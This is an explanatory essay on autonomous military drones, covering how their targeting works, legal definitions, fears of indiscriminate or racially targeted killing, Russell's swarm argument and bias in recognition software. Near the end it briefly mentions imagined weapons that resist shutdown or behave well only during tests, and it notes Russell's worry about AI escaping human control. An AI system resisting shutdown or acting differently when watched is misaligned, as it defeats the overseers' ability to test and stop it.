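# Autonomous military drones and the risk of indiscriminate or racially targeted killing

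## What autonomous drones are and what people fear from them

A military drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. An armed drone either carries bombs or missiles, or has a single explosive charge and destroys itself by flying into the target. For most of their history, a person on the ground has flown drones by radio and chosen their targets. Software now does a growing part of the flying and targeting. Some weapons can do all of it after launch, though reports differ on how often armies use them this way.

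People fear that these weapons will kill indiscriminately and that nobody will be able to stop them. They also fear that the weapons will single people out by race or ethnicity. Both fears are usually stated loosely, and much of the argument comes from people using the same words for different things.

### One strike, from search to attack

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, uses this definition in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes nearly the same wording from the US Defense Department. In an earlier paper, the ICRC (2016) broke "select and attack" into steps: search for or detect a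 target, identify it, track it, select it, then use force. Following one strike through these steps shows how drones differ. Suppose an army wants to hit supply trucks on a road behind the enemy's front line.

The operator of a remotely piloted drone searches a road through the drone's camera, sees a shape, judges that it is an army truck and not a farmer's, decides to hit it, and flies the drone into it. The radio link is the weak point, because if the enemy jams it, the operator loses control of the drone.

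Terminal guidance is designed to overcome jamming. The operator still finds, identifies and selects the target, but once it is marked on the screen, software tracks it and steers the drone over the last stretch, with or without a radio link. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, in *ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия*, describes software-guided final approaches as already widespread. By the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that a person has already picked does not make a drone an autonomous weapon.

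Before launching an autonomous weapon, people choose a stretch of road, a period of time and a description of what counts as a target. The software then scans the road, selects something that fits the description and attacks it. The people who launched the weapon may never have seen the target.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
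| Search | Person | Person | Software, within limits that people set before launch |
| Identify | Person | Person | Software |
| Select | Person | Person | Software |
| Attack | Person | Person gives the order, software steers | Software |

The hard cases fall between the last two columns. Vesti.bg's description of "semi-autonomous" drones covers both those whose operator picks a target and those whose operator picks only an area, though these can be different weapons. A drone has terminal guidance if a person chose the specific truck it attacks. It is autonomous if a person chose only the valley and the software found the truck there, whatever the manufacturer calls it. News stories about "AI drones" often don't say whether a person or the software chose the target.

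A weapon can still count as autonomous when a human supervises it. The US definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a sentry gun that its owner can switch off, but that selects targets and shoots by itself while it is on.

The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence either, so it covers landmines. Lundgren and Wood add missile interceptors and missiles that home in on enemy radar, both decades old, and complain that such a broad definition is of limited use in debate. Narrower definitions have a worse problem, because they can let a government deny having autonomous weapons. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which allowed it to say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons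 and planned none. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this definition had a political purpose. An official's claim that no such weapons exist therefore depends on which definition the official is using.

States have meanwhile moved towards the broad definition. They discuss these weapons in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair told delegates that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report's definition, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, follows the American one but adds that the weapon can cause loss of life.

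Two related terms cause confusion. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets to people, who then decide whether to attack. It is not an autonomous weapon, even if those people decide hastily. A swarm is a set of drones that coordinate with one another, so a thousand drones launched at once are not a swarm if each operates independently.

### What the software "decides"

An autonomous drone selects a target by comparing what it senses with a target profile, a description, such as an object class or a sensor pattern, that people store before launch. Describing this comparison as deciding whom to kill makes it sound more like a soldier's thinking than it is. The ICRC's examples of what a profile can contain include the shape of a military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. Its explainer *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* adds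 the movement of a person. In *Target profiles* (2020), the weapons-policy group Article 36 proposed defining the whole class of weapons around the use of such profiles.

In flight, the drone's sensors take measurements continuously. If the sensor is a camera, software typically scores how closely the objects in each image resemble the profile. When a score passes a threshold that people set beforehand, the software registers a match, which triggers the attack. A landmine works in a similar way but uses a single measurement, such as weight.

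None of this requires intention or awareness. According to *Warfare*, no machine yet has anything like moral agency, and all of today's weapons are tools that people use. The ICRC says that a human always makes the decision to launch, and that humans remain legally accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful.

Anything the profile leaves out therefore has no effect on the attack. A truck full of ammunition and the same model full of refugees can look identical from above. A false positive is a person or object wrongly matched to the target profile, such as the refugees' truck matched to the profile of an enemy supply vehicle. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argues that machines cannot assess context the way humans can, according to the Common Dreams article *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. This seems right for a device that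 compares images with a stored description, but it leaves open how well frightened or angry people assess context.

### What "indiscriminate" means

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, defines an indiscriminate attack as one that the attacker has not directed at a specific military target, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The standard example is shelling a whole town because enemy troops are somewhere in it. The definition is based on distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and wounded or surrendering soldiers are protected too.

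The legal meaning of "indiscriminate" is narrower than the everyday one. Gunmen who pick out civilians and shoot them have deliberately broken the rule of distinction, but their attack is not indiscriminate in the legal sense. This matters because a drone that cannot tell people apart might kill indiscriminately, while one that recognises and kills members of one ethnic group has to tell people apart rather well.

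Some weapons are indiscriminate by nature because even the most careful user could not direct them at a specific military target. The ICRC puts into this class any autonomous weapon whose behaviour its users cannot understand, predict or explain, and compares using one to "blind firing". It does not put every autonomous weapon in this class, and it notes that armies now mostly use autonomous weapons against things like missiles and radars, in places without civilians.

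### Three meanings of "unstoppable"

The launching side may be unable to recall the weapon. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but it lands soon after firing, roughly where it was aimed, whereas an autonomous drone may still be looking for targets when a school bus turns onto the road. The ICRC says that the defensive systems armies already use let an operator cancel or suspend an attack. It wants a treaty to require that all autonomous weapons that remain legal allow timely intervention and deactivation, with self-destruction where necessary. This is harder to achieve with drones that can work through jamming, because jamming that fails to stop the drone may still block its operator's commands.

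Another fear is that defenders cannot stop the attack. Whether they can depends on interceptors, numbers and money, and most of this problem would exist with human pilots too. Autonomy makes defense harder because a drone that needs no radio link leaves the defender no link to jam, and an attacker who needs no pilots can fly more drones at once.

People also fear that the system will act against its orders. In the popular version of this fear, a machine turns on its makers. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), and unforeseen interactions with other weapons. It also worries about software that keeps learning after launch and so applies force in ways its user did not foresee, and about complex swarms whose joint behaviour a commander could know only as a set of probabilities. Lundgren and Wood give a reason to worry less about software that keeps learning. They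 argue that a weapon that can rewrite its own program in the field could almost certainly not go through the testing that armies must do before fielding it, though this is reassuring only to the extent that armies do the testing.

People confuse these meanings, but they should keep them separate. A drone that its owner can't recall may still be easy to shoot down. Another may be impossible to recall or shoot down even though it follows its orders exactly, and then the killing is the work of whoever launched it, not the result of a malfunction.

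### Two forms of racial targeting

The fear of racial targeting covers two different events. In one, people deliberately use the weapon against an ethnic group. They include in the target profile a feature they believe identifies the group, and if the weapon works, it kills the people they intended to kill.

In the other, nobody intends to target a racial group. The profile describes an armed fighter, but the recognition software mistakes people from one group for fighters more often than people from another. This is a form of algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in how a system treats or misjudges groups of people.

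If engineers make recognition software equally accurate for everyone, it will make fewer biased errors, but it may also become a better tool for someone planning a massacre. Testing and retraining can reduce errors but won't stop a government that wants the killing. Biased error and deliberate targeting can also be hard to separate. A commander who knows that the software mistakes members of one group for fighters, and launches anyway, has made a choice, even if he didn't include ethnicity in the target profile.

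One proposal, to forbid all autonomous weapons that target people, would address both forms. It would rule out any target profile that describes people, including one based on ethnicity. Automated Decision Research, in *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), calls the need for this prohibition a central issue in the international discussions, and the ICRC supports the prohibition.

### How widely people oppose such weapons

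Most people polled about lethal autonomous weapons oppose them. Surveys by the market research company Ipsos for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found 56% opposed in 2017 and 61% opposed across 26 countries in late 2018 (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…*, 2019). In the 2018 survey, opposition reached 78% in Turkey, while half of the respondents in India were in favour. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reported a repeat in 28 countries, with 61% again opposed and 21% in favour. For the newest multi-country poll, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries early in 2026 to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest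 in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89) and was highest in Taiwan (5.06). Respondents also agreed strongly that machines should never decide over life and death without human control (5.49 in China, 6.17 in Germany). The word "defence" probably explains part of this difference. Because the published results are averages rather than shares of people for and against, we can't tell from them whether opposition has grown or shrunk since 2021.

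### Where the disagreement lies

Polls measure how uneasy people are about autonomous drones, which is poor evidence about the weapons themselves. There are three main positions on whether indiscriminate or racially targeted killing by these drones is a near-term military risk, meaning a risk within about five years from weapons that exist or are in development.

Some people fear that swarms could let a few people destroy whole populations, or one ethnic group within a population, without needing thousands of willing soldiers. Others think disaster is likelier to come from error and bias, with software matching the wrong people, perhaps some groups more than others, and a strike following before anybody checks. Sceptics think both camps overrate the machines or underrate how badly humans already behave. Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons* mentions a roboticist who thinks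 such weapons kill more selectively than scared soldiers do.

A person could hold parts of all three views, and much of the disagreement between them is factual. They differ on how much drones already decide for themselves in war, whether anyone can stop an autonomous attack in each of the three senses, whether a drone can pick out people by race or ethnicity at all, and whether recognition errors fall more heavily on some racial groups. The mass-killing view also depends on whether human soldiers hold back from atrocities often enough that replacing them would remove a real safeguard. If law and military policy forbid the worst of these uses, it also matters whether the prohibitions hold in a war that someone is losing.

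## The case that drone swarms could kill whole populations or ethnic groups

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks small autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction, like nuclear, chemical and biological arms. He made this argument to diplomats at the CCW in 2015, and he explains it most fully in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology (2022). His concern is that very few people would be needed to carry out a mass killing with these drones, even if the drones never malfunction or turn on their makers.

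### Removing the pilot

Killing many people with rifles takes many shooters. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, points out that a government that buys twice as many rifles must also find twice as many people to fire them. Remotely piloted drones have a similar limit. Even the smallest can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026). At that rate, flying 10,000 at once would require 60,000 people who were willing to take part.

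Autonomous drones don't each need a pilot, so the number of pilots doesn't limit the size of an attack. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell compared autonomous weapons to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task on as much hardware as the company buys. Computer scientists call this scalability, and Russell called it "a logical consequence of autonomy" on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021).

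This argument is nearly right. If nobody has to supervise each attack, then by definition the number of supervisors no longer limits the number of simultaneous attacks. But some of those six people maintain the drone, and targeting software doesn't replace them. Someone still has to build, store, charge, move and arm every drone. Autonomy reduces the number of people needed per weapon, probably by a lot, but how much depends on logistics.

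Armies already send pilotless drones and missiles along pre-programmed paths to fixed coordinates, and they can launch as many as they own. An autonomous drone differs because it can look for a person, who may have moved since the launch. Russell's argument therefore depends on software that finds people well enough, not just on the absence of a pilot. The drones wouldn't have to form a swarm in the strict sense, since a million drones that never communicated could still carry out a massacre, though less efficiently.

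### A million drones in a container

Russell next argues that a weapon with no human on board or at the trigger can be far smaller, cheaper and more agile than a tank, an attack helicopter or a soldier with a gun. He imagines a four-rotor drone, smaller than a tin of shoe polish, that can kill one person at close range. He writes that an ordinary shipping container could hold a million of them.

Russell's scenario is speculative, as he says. SlashGear's *A Simple Container Full Of 100 Deadly Drones Could Be The Future* describes a container launcher, announced by its manufacturer in May 2026, that holds up to 100 drones. That is a ten-thousandth of the million drones in Russell's container, but they are much bigger than the ones he has in mind, so the comparison doesn't prove his container impossible.

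Autonomous weapons aren't necessarily cheap. An autonomous tank would still be expensive, and Russell told Freedberg in an interview for *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) that he isn't too worried about swarms of tanks. Removing the crew makes tiny weapons possible, but someone would still have to decide to make millions of them. Russell said that the technology for a working prototype already existed and that mass production was the barrier. This part of the case therefore depends on a prediction about what governments and companies will choose to manufacture.

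In 2017 he also guessed that a wartime crash project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, could produce such weapons in less than two years, and he repeated the estimate in 2021. The time that has passed doesn't refute his estimate, because it assumed a crash project. Still, he said on the podcast that he almost wondered why the publicly known technology wasn't further along. One possible reason is that the governments best able to build this weapon have wanted other weapons more.

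### Why selectivity would suit genocide

Russell writes that a properly programmed swarm could kill only a city's men and boys aged 12 to 60, or only the people of one ethnicity or religion, without leaving a radioactive crater or ruining valuable property. A nuclear weapon kills everyone within reach, including any of the attacker's own people who live there. A swarm could therefore appeal to a government that wanted to remove a group and keep its land. Russell adds that the killing could grow gradually from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand. Other governments would then have no single event, like a nuclear explosion, that plainly required a response.

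These examples are as speculative as the container example. They assume that a drone's sensors can identify ethnicity or religion, but a drone can be autonomous without that ability. Some of the starkest examples, in which drones kill everyone who looks white, or black, or Asian, come from the journalist Freedberg rather than from Russell.

Russell thinks the software could be fairly poor. He told Crowder that a drone of this kind would need to be only 90 percent reliable, and that even 50 percent would be fine. This is true if the unreliable drones miss their targets, because the attacker can send more. But if they mistake outsiders for members of the group, sending more drones kills more outsiders, and the weapon loses the selectivity that made it attractive.

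Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, offers a version of the argument that avoids this problem (2026). On a battlefield, software has to distinguish enemies from camouflaged allies and cope with decoys. An attacker willing to kill any civilian needs much less capable software. If Choussat is right, a weapon against a whole population will arrive before a weapon against one group within it, although an ethnic group that lives apart in its own towns could be attacked with either. He writes that whether cheap mass swarms take 5, 10 or 15 years matters less than preparing for them, though only the 5-year figure would make them a near-term risk.

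### Why Russell thinks the focus on accidents was a mistake

The CCW first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014, largely out of worry about accidents. A UN report had warned the year before that the weapons might kill civilians by mistake, and the campaign group Human Rights Watch gave the example of children playing with toy guns. Russell came to see this emphasis as "a strategic mistake" because an objection about accuracy gets weaker every time the software improves, though he still called accidents a real concern in 2021.

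American and British delegates told the CCW that automated target identification could protect civilians by making attacks more precise. Russell replies that the delegates assume armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If other people use them, more often and against other targets, far more civilians could die even though each drone makes fewer errors. The engineering skills needed to make these weapons precise can also be used to build weapons for killing civilians.

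Russell also had a tactical reason for appealing to governments' self-interest. He doubted that governments that distrust one another's morals would give up a weapon on moral grounds. As a precedent, he cited President Nixon, who renounced biological weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would ultimately make the United States less secure. By Russell's account, his talk in Geneva made him extremely popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British.

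Russell is right that better accuracy doesn't protect civilians from a user who wants to kill them. But this doesn't show that deliberate mass killing is more likely than accidental killing, because a careless army is enough to cause an accident, while genocide by drone requires someone who wants to commit it and a factory to make the drones.

### *Slaughterbots*

Officials kept mistaking Russell's warning for one about rebellious robots. A senior US defence official once assured him, in all seriousness, that there was no risk of Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Russell decided that a film of his own would make the point better and wrote a one-page outline. The Future of Life Institute paid for the production, and *Slaughterbots* premiered at the CCW in November 2017.

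The film lasts less than eight minutes and has two storylines. In one, the head of a fictional arms company demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills a mannequin, and claims that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city. In the other, unidentified attackers use the drones against people including members of the US Congress and university students. Russell told Crowder that he wanted to show how autonomous weapons "automatically" become weapons of mass destruction, because people can launch as many as they want.

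The drone in the film is computer-generated, though many of Russell's colleagues thought the sales pitch was for a real one. The Russian ambassador angrily told Russell that such weapons couldn't exist for another 25 or 30 years. The film dramatises the argument without testing it, so it isn't evidence for it. Its boldest claim is that nothing can stop the drones. When Crowder asked about this, Russell said that of course a salesman would say so, but added that he knew of no effective countermeasures. The military analyst Paul Scharre listed several countermeasures for Breaking Defense, including jamming, nets and bullets.

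### Whether swarms count as weapons of mass destruction

The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to Kallenborn (2020). In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, he examines whether Russell's label is accurate. The term "weapon of mass destruction" has no settled meaning. Kallenborn cites a count of 20 definitions within the US government alone, some of which list types of weapon while others go by the amount of destruction. He therefore looks at why people treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a separate class, and finds three reasons: how much harm they do, the moral objections to them, and the way they kill. He then applies these tests to armed, fully autonomous swarms, whose drones move, choose targets and coordinate without human control.

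He concludes that drone swarms meet the harm criterion for weapons of mass destruction. They are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction, but an attacker can add drones until the attack exceeds any threshold for mass casualties. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he notes that the chip maker Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018.

This test is too easy to meet. Enough artillery shells would also exceed any threshold, and Kallenborn himself rejects definitions based only on effect because they would include large conventional explosives. The main difference between a swarm and a pile of shells or rifles is, as Russell points out, that one person could launch the whole swarm, and the drones would then find their victims without more people to operate them.

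Kallenborn's moral objection to weapons of mass destruction is that attackers can't use them without killing civilians. He argues that drone swarms raise a similar problem because their software can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. It might mistake a rake for a rifle, or fail to notice that a soldier is wounded and therefore protected. A person could approve each target for a few drones, but not for tens of thousands at once. Kallenborn also said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that, because the drones coordinate, one drone's mistake can spread to all the others.

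This part of the case depends on the quality of the software, which Kallenborn judged in 2020. He accepts that with better recognition, swarms might no longer count as weapons of mass destruction. Russell also gives them that label, but he thinks better recognition would make them worse, because they could pick their victims more exactly. Kallenborn also warns that some states may want swarms for genocide, because signs of ethnicity are often visible.

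Swarms fail the third test because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives, whereas the recognised weapons of mass destruction use disease, poison or radiation. Kallenborn's case therefore rests on the other two tests, and swarms may later fail one of those. Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist quoted in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, doubts that small anti-personnel drones are weapons of mass destruction and says that any weapon can be abused.

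Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction has practical consequences. Treaties ban such weapons from the seabed and from orbit without defining them, so it is unclear whether the bans cover swarms. Kallenborn also cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17 percent of respondents favoured US military involvement in Syria, rising to 63 percent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

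Kallenborn and Choussat disagree about what a government would gain from owning such a swarm. Kallenborn thinks it would make a poor deterrent, because an enemy with good defences might not believe the threat. Choussat thinks it would tempt states without nuclear weapons, because a swarm would be easier to control than biological weapons and could threaten a city more reliably than gas could. Both expect civilians to be the easiest targets.

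### Who would get them

American officials told Russell that the United States would never use autonomous weapons for massacres, but he considers this beside the point. He said on the podcast that 75 million Kalashnikov rifles are in private hands, and that it is naive to expect armies that buy millions of small armed drones to keep them all. Terrorists have struggled with chemical and biological weapons partly because no company sells them, but companies already sell autonomous drones. The World Economic Forum (2022) gives the example of the Turkish-made Kargu, which the UN says reached non-state forces in Libya despite an arms embargo.

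Kallenborn partly agreed. He expected simple groups of quadcopters to spread, but thought huge swarms combining different kinds of vehicle would stay with the more advanced military powers. To show that money doesn't guarantee technical ability, he cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect had about a billion dollars, yet a member who fell into a vat of what it believed was botulinum toxin climbed out unharmed. Russell replied that small, simple drones were exactly what worried him.

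Both have kept up the warning. In February 2025 Russell told the news agency AFP, in Fichou's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*, that terrorists could buy small autonomous weapons "by the million" and tell them to kill anyone of a given age, gender, ethnic group or religion. That June, in *From Autonomy to Swarms*, Kallenborn and Sullivan (2025) took Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases with 117 smuggled quadcopters as a sign of a grim future for the United States. But human pilots steered those drones to their targets, so the attack shows how much a small force can do with cheap drones even without autonomy. Russell himself had said in 2017 that attacks with a few dozen drones don't require it. By September 2026, when he spoke to NDTV for *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, his main subject was AI that escapes human control, which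 is a different danger from a swarm that follows orders to kill.

Terrorists can buy millions of drones only if someone else mass-produces them. Russell accepts this, so he wants a treaty against mass production, which he thinks would work even if a few people kept building drones in garages. Choussat is more pessimistic because the parts have so many civilian uses that governments would struggle to restrict them.

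A repressive government can order drones from its own factories, so it doesn't need a black market. Help Net Security's opinion article *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) calls deliberate use by governments against civilians the gravest danger, though it accepts the use of autonomous weapons against military targets. Kallenborn expects some states to refuse to build autonomous swarms, for practical or ethical reasons, and others to build them. As evidence, he cites how often governments have bombed or gassed civilians with the weapons they already had.

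## The case that drones would kill the wrong people by error and bias

Russell's scenario depends on someone wanting a massacre. Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and the coalition Stop Killer Robots worry at least as much that an army intending to obey the law might launch an autonomous weapon at what it believes are enemy fighters and kill other people. Two of these groups and Amnesty International called for a treaty in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), listing indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias among the dangers.

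### Why legal status is hard to sense

A camera can't always show whether the law allows an attack on someone. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. Attacking him is illegal if he wants the weapons for himself. If he is stealing them to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in the fighting and is a lawful target while he does it, though the theft could look identical in either case.

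Even soldiers are hard to target lawfully, because they stop being legal targets when they are wounded or surrender. A drone might be programmed to attack anyone who matches the profile of a person with a rifle. A soldier shooting from a trench matches that profile, and the law allows the attack. If shrapnel then hits him and he passes out with the rifle under his arm, he still matches the profile, but attacking him is now illegal. He might wake up and crawl towards the enemy's line to get medical help, which could look like an assault, then pick up the rifle to throw it away. The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and one about to shoulder it could produce similar sensor readings. The soldier's legal status can change within seconds, but the drone's operators may have launched it half an hour earlier.

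A drone programmed to spare people with raised arms could still kill people who surrender in other ways. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a February 2025 workshop where 15 experts discussed a similar case. They considered an imaginary loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, which was programmed not to fire when it detected arms above a head. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures. Surrenders are also rare, so training data contain few examples. The white flag is ambiguous too. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, France and Belgium take it as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a request to talk. Armies also have a reason to keep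 any exception narrow, because one that covered every kind of surrender would let enemy soldiers protect themselves by faking it.

Fighters without uniforms make this worse, because an attacker has to judge their intentions. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argues that this means reading tone of voice, facial expressions and body language, which people can do because they identify with other people. It calls the assumption that engineers would solve the problem "not credible". In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, makes the more careful claim that the technology the ICRC is seeing now can't understand context as a human does.

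Haines's version is easier to defend. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of the limits of today's technology, and pointed to the sensors in self-driving cars. Recognition software has improved enormously since then and may eventually be able to recognise a surrender. But a self-driving car has an easier task, because it has to avoid hitting everybody and so doesn't need to identify anyone. A drone could hold fire whenever an identification was uncertain, but the army using it would then miss many targets.

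Another good reply is that artillery shells can't recognise surrender either, and armies fire them legally every day. The ICRC would answer that the person who fires a shell chooses what to aim at and when.

### Not knowing what the weapon will hit

Someone who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the person or object it strikes, and probably won't know exactly when or where the strike will happen. The law still requires a human to judge whether each attack is legal. After launch it may be too late, so the ICRC concludes that commanders must make this judgement beforehand, for every strike that could happen anywhere in the area while the weapon is active.

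Suppose a weapon's target profile describes a model of truck that both soldiers and farmers drive. A civilian truck that the army has borrowed to carry troops is a lawful target only while the army is using it, so a commander's correct judgement may be wrong an hour later. The surroundings matter too, because the law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Destroying the truck might be legal on an empty road but not outside a clinic, and the commander doesn't know where the weapon will strike it. The longer the weapon operates and the larger the area it covers, the more possibilities the commander has to consider. If civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger the weapon, the ICRC would class launching it as an indiscriminate attack, even if it never malfunctioned.

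The ICRC calls landmines "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because the soldier who buries a mine doesn't know who will set it off. Governments first tried to make mines safer by regulating their use, and in 1996 they agreed on fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines could stay active. A year later, most governments decided that this wasn't enough and banned mines triggered by people, though not those meant for vehicles. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people follows this precedent.

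The comparison with mines works well for the trigger but less well for how long the weapon stays dangerous. Mines can kill people decades after a war, whereas a small drone's battery runs out the same day. In *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a statement to the CCW, the United States proposed using autonomy to make munitions destroy or deactivate themselves, which would reduce the danger they leave behind. But a mine stays where somebody put it, so people can map a minefield and fence it off, which they can't do with a drone that is searching for targets.

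*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) is the fullest reply to the ICRC. It argues that commanders can legally use an autonomous weapon without having a specific target in mind. They can use it in an area that is itself a military objective, or against a class of military targets that it hits reliably enough. They must also take feasible precautions, such as issuing warnings, monitoring the weapon or having it deactivate itself. The paper adds that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction isn't in itself a violation of the law. Under this standard legal position, an army could kill the wrong people without breaking any rule.

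The United States seems right that not knowing the exact target doesn't make an attack illegal. The ICRC effectively accepts this, since it would still allow autonomous weapons against tanks, radars and warships. But the American example of a reliable weapon is a system that shoots down incoming projectiles, which don't look like civilians, so it does little to justify a weapon that targets people or trucks that might be civilian.

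### How bias could get into the software

Even a drone that rarely makes mistakes could make most of them about the same group of people. Bruun and Bo, two SIPRI researchers, wrote on an ICRC blog in 2025 that this could happen if the software classified harmless people as threats or failed to detect them at all.

One source of bias is training data. SIPRI points out that if the internet has more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones because of skewed news coverage, software trained on those pictures may be more likely to classify black people as threats. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) raises a similar concern about young men. Most soldiers in historical military records are men, so software trained on those records could learn to treat being male as a sign of being a fighter. The error could grow if the software keeps learning during a war in which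 it mostly encounters male fighters.

Human Rights Watch also infers from studies of commercial face and speech recognition that autonomous weapons would misidentify people of colour more often. The inference is weaker for a drone that looks for trucks or rifles from a distance, because it doesn't need to recognise faces or voices.

Bias can also come from decisions about what to look for. When fighters don't wear uniforms, engineers need proxies, which are detectable signs that supposedly indicate a fighter. SIPRI's examples include using a prepaid phone and moving in an armed group. But migrant workers often use prepaid phones, and in some places groups of men carry rifles to hunt or to fire into the air at celebrations. This is the most convincing version of the argument because it doesn't depend on poor recognition. A drone that identified every rifle correctly could still kill a hunting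 party. Nearly all the victims could come from one community even if the engineers never thought about ethnicity.

A system that adjusts to feedback can also absorb its users' preferences, according to SIPRI. Stop Killer Robots compares this to predictive policing, in which software uses crime statistics to send police to poor and often black neighbourhoods, and the extra policing feeds back into the data. Human Rights Watch quotes the law professor Thompson Chengeta, who expects many users of autonomous weapons to be states that already use lethal force disproportionately against communities of colour. If he is right, those communities would suffer most of the errors even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

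Disabled people could be at risk in both of the ways Bruun and Bo describe. Software might misclassify a shiny cane held close to the body as a gun, and Human Rights Watch cites a scholar's test in which an AI model would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair. Software trained without pictures of wheelchairs might also fail to detect the people using them. It could then count a street as empty when they were in it, though it wouldn't select them as targets. SIPRI considers this danger greatest for decision-support systems that estimate how many civilians are near a target.

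SIPRI based its findings on published research, five interviews and the workshop's hypothetical cases. The findings show how bias could lead an autonomous weapon to kill people, but they don't show that any such weapon has killed more people from one group because of bias.

Bruun and Bo agree that soldiers are biased too, but argue that software works faster and on a larger scale, which leaves people less time to notice a mistake. Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, told a UN meeting that AI amplifies human bias (Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*). Human Rights Watch adds that people can learn to check their prejudices and can be punished for acting on them.

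Yet engineers can run software on thousands of test images before a war and count its errors for each group, which nobody can do with a platoon. Critics undersell this advantage. SIPRI itself recommends such testing, and also recommends training the software on data from the place where the army will use the weapon. But collecting that data can mean putting the local population under surveillance, and private companies train many of the underlying models before anyone knows where an army will use them. Tests can also reveal bias only against groups that the testers included.

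### New conditions and identical copies

A more basic problem with good test results is that developers commonly split one dataset at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other, as Colijn and Podar (2025) explain in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The test pictures then come from the same places, seasons and armies as the training pictures. A high score shows that the software works under those conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that the software will work elsewhere.

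Targeting software can lose accuracy during a war as armies get new uniforms, civilians flee along new roads, and enemies try to fool the sensors. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent during a conflict, so even data that represented the population well at the start could soon be out of date. Colijn and Podar also imagine weapons that resist being shut down or behave well only during tests, but those scenarios are much more speculative than an ordinary loss of accuracy.

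Identical software also changes who suffers from the errors. Suppose that soldiers and drones both wrongly attack one in every hundred civilians they encounter. One soldier might misjudge a man with a spade, while another fires at someone running. But drones that all run the same software could all mistake a spade for a weapon, so every drone would attack a man carrying one, even though most soldiers might not. Copying the software concentrates the deaths among people who share some feature, until somebody notices the pattern. It doesn't by itself kill more people, because the average error rate is the same.

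Copying also helps with repairs, because once engineers find the spade problem, they can correct it in every drone far faster than an army could retrain every soldier. In a working paper for the CCW, the United States (2019) argued that autonomous technology could make it easier to investigate incidents and correct errors. But someone has to find the error first, and a strike with no human watching may leave little evidence of why it happened. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* describes a Russian drone, of a type able to attack without an operator's final decision, that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. We can't tell from the deaths alone whether software misidentified something or a person chose the petrol station.

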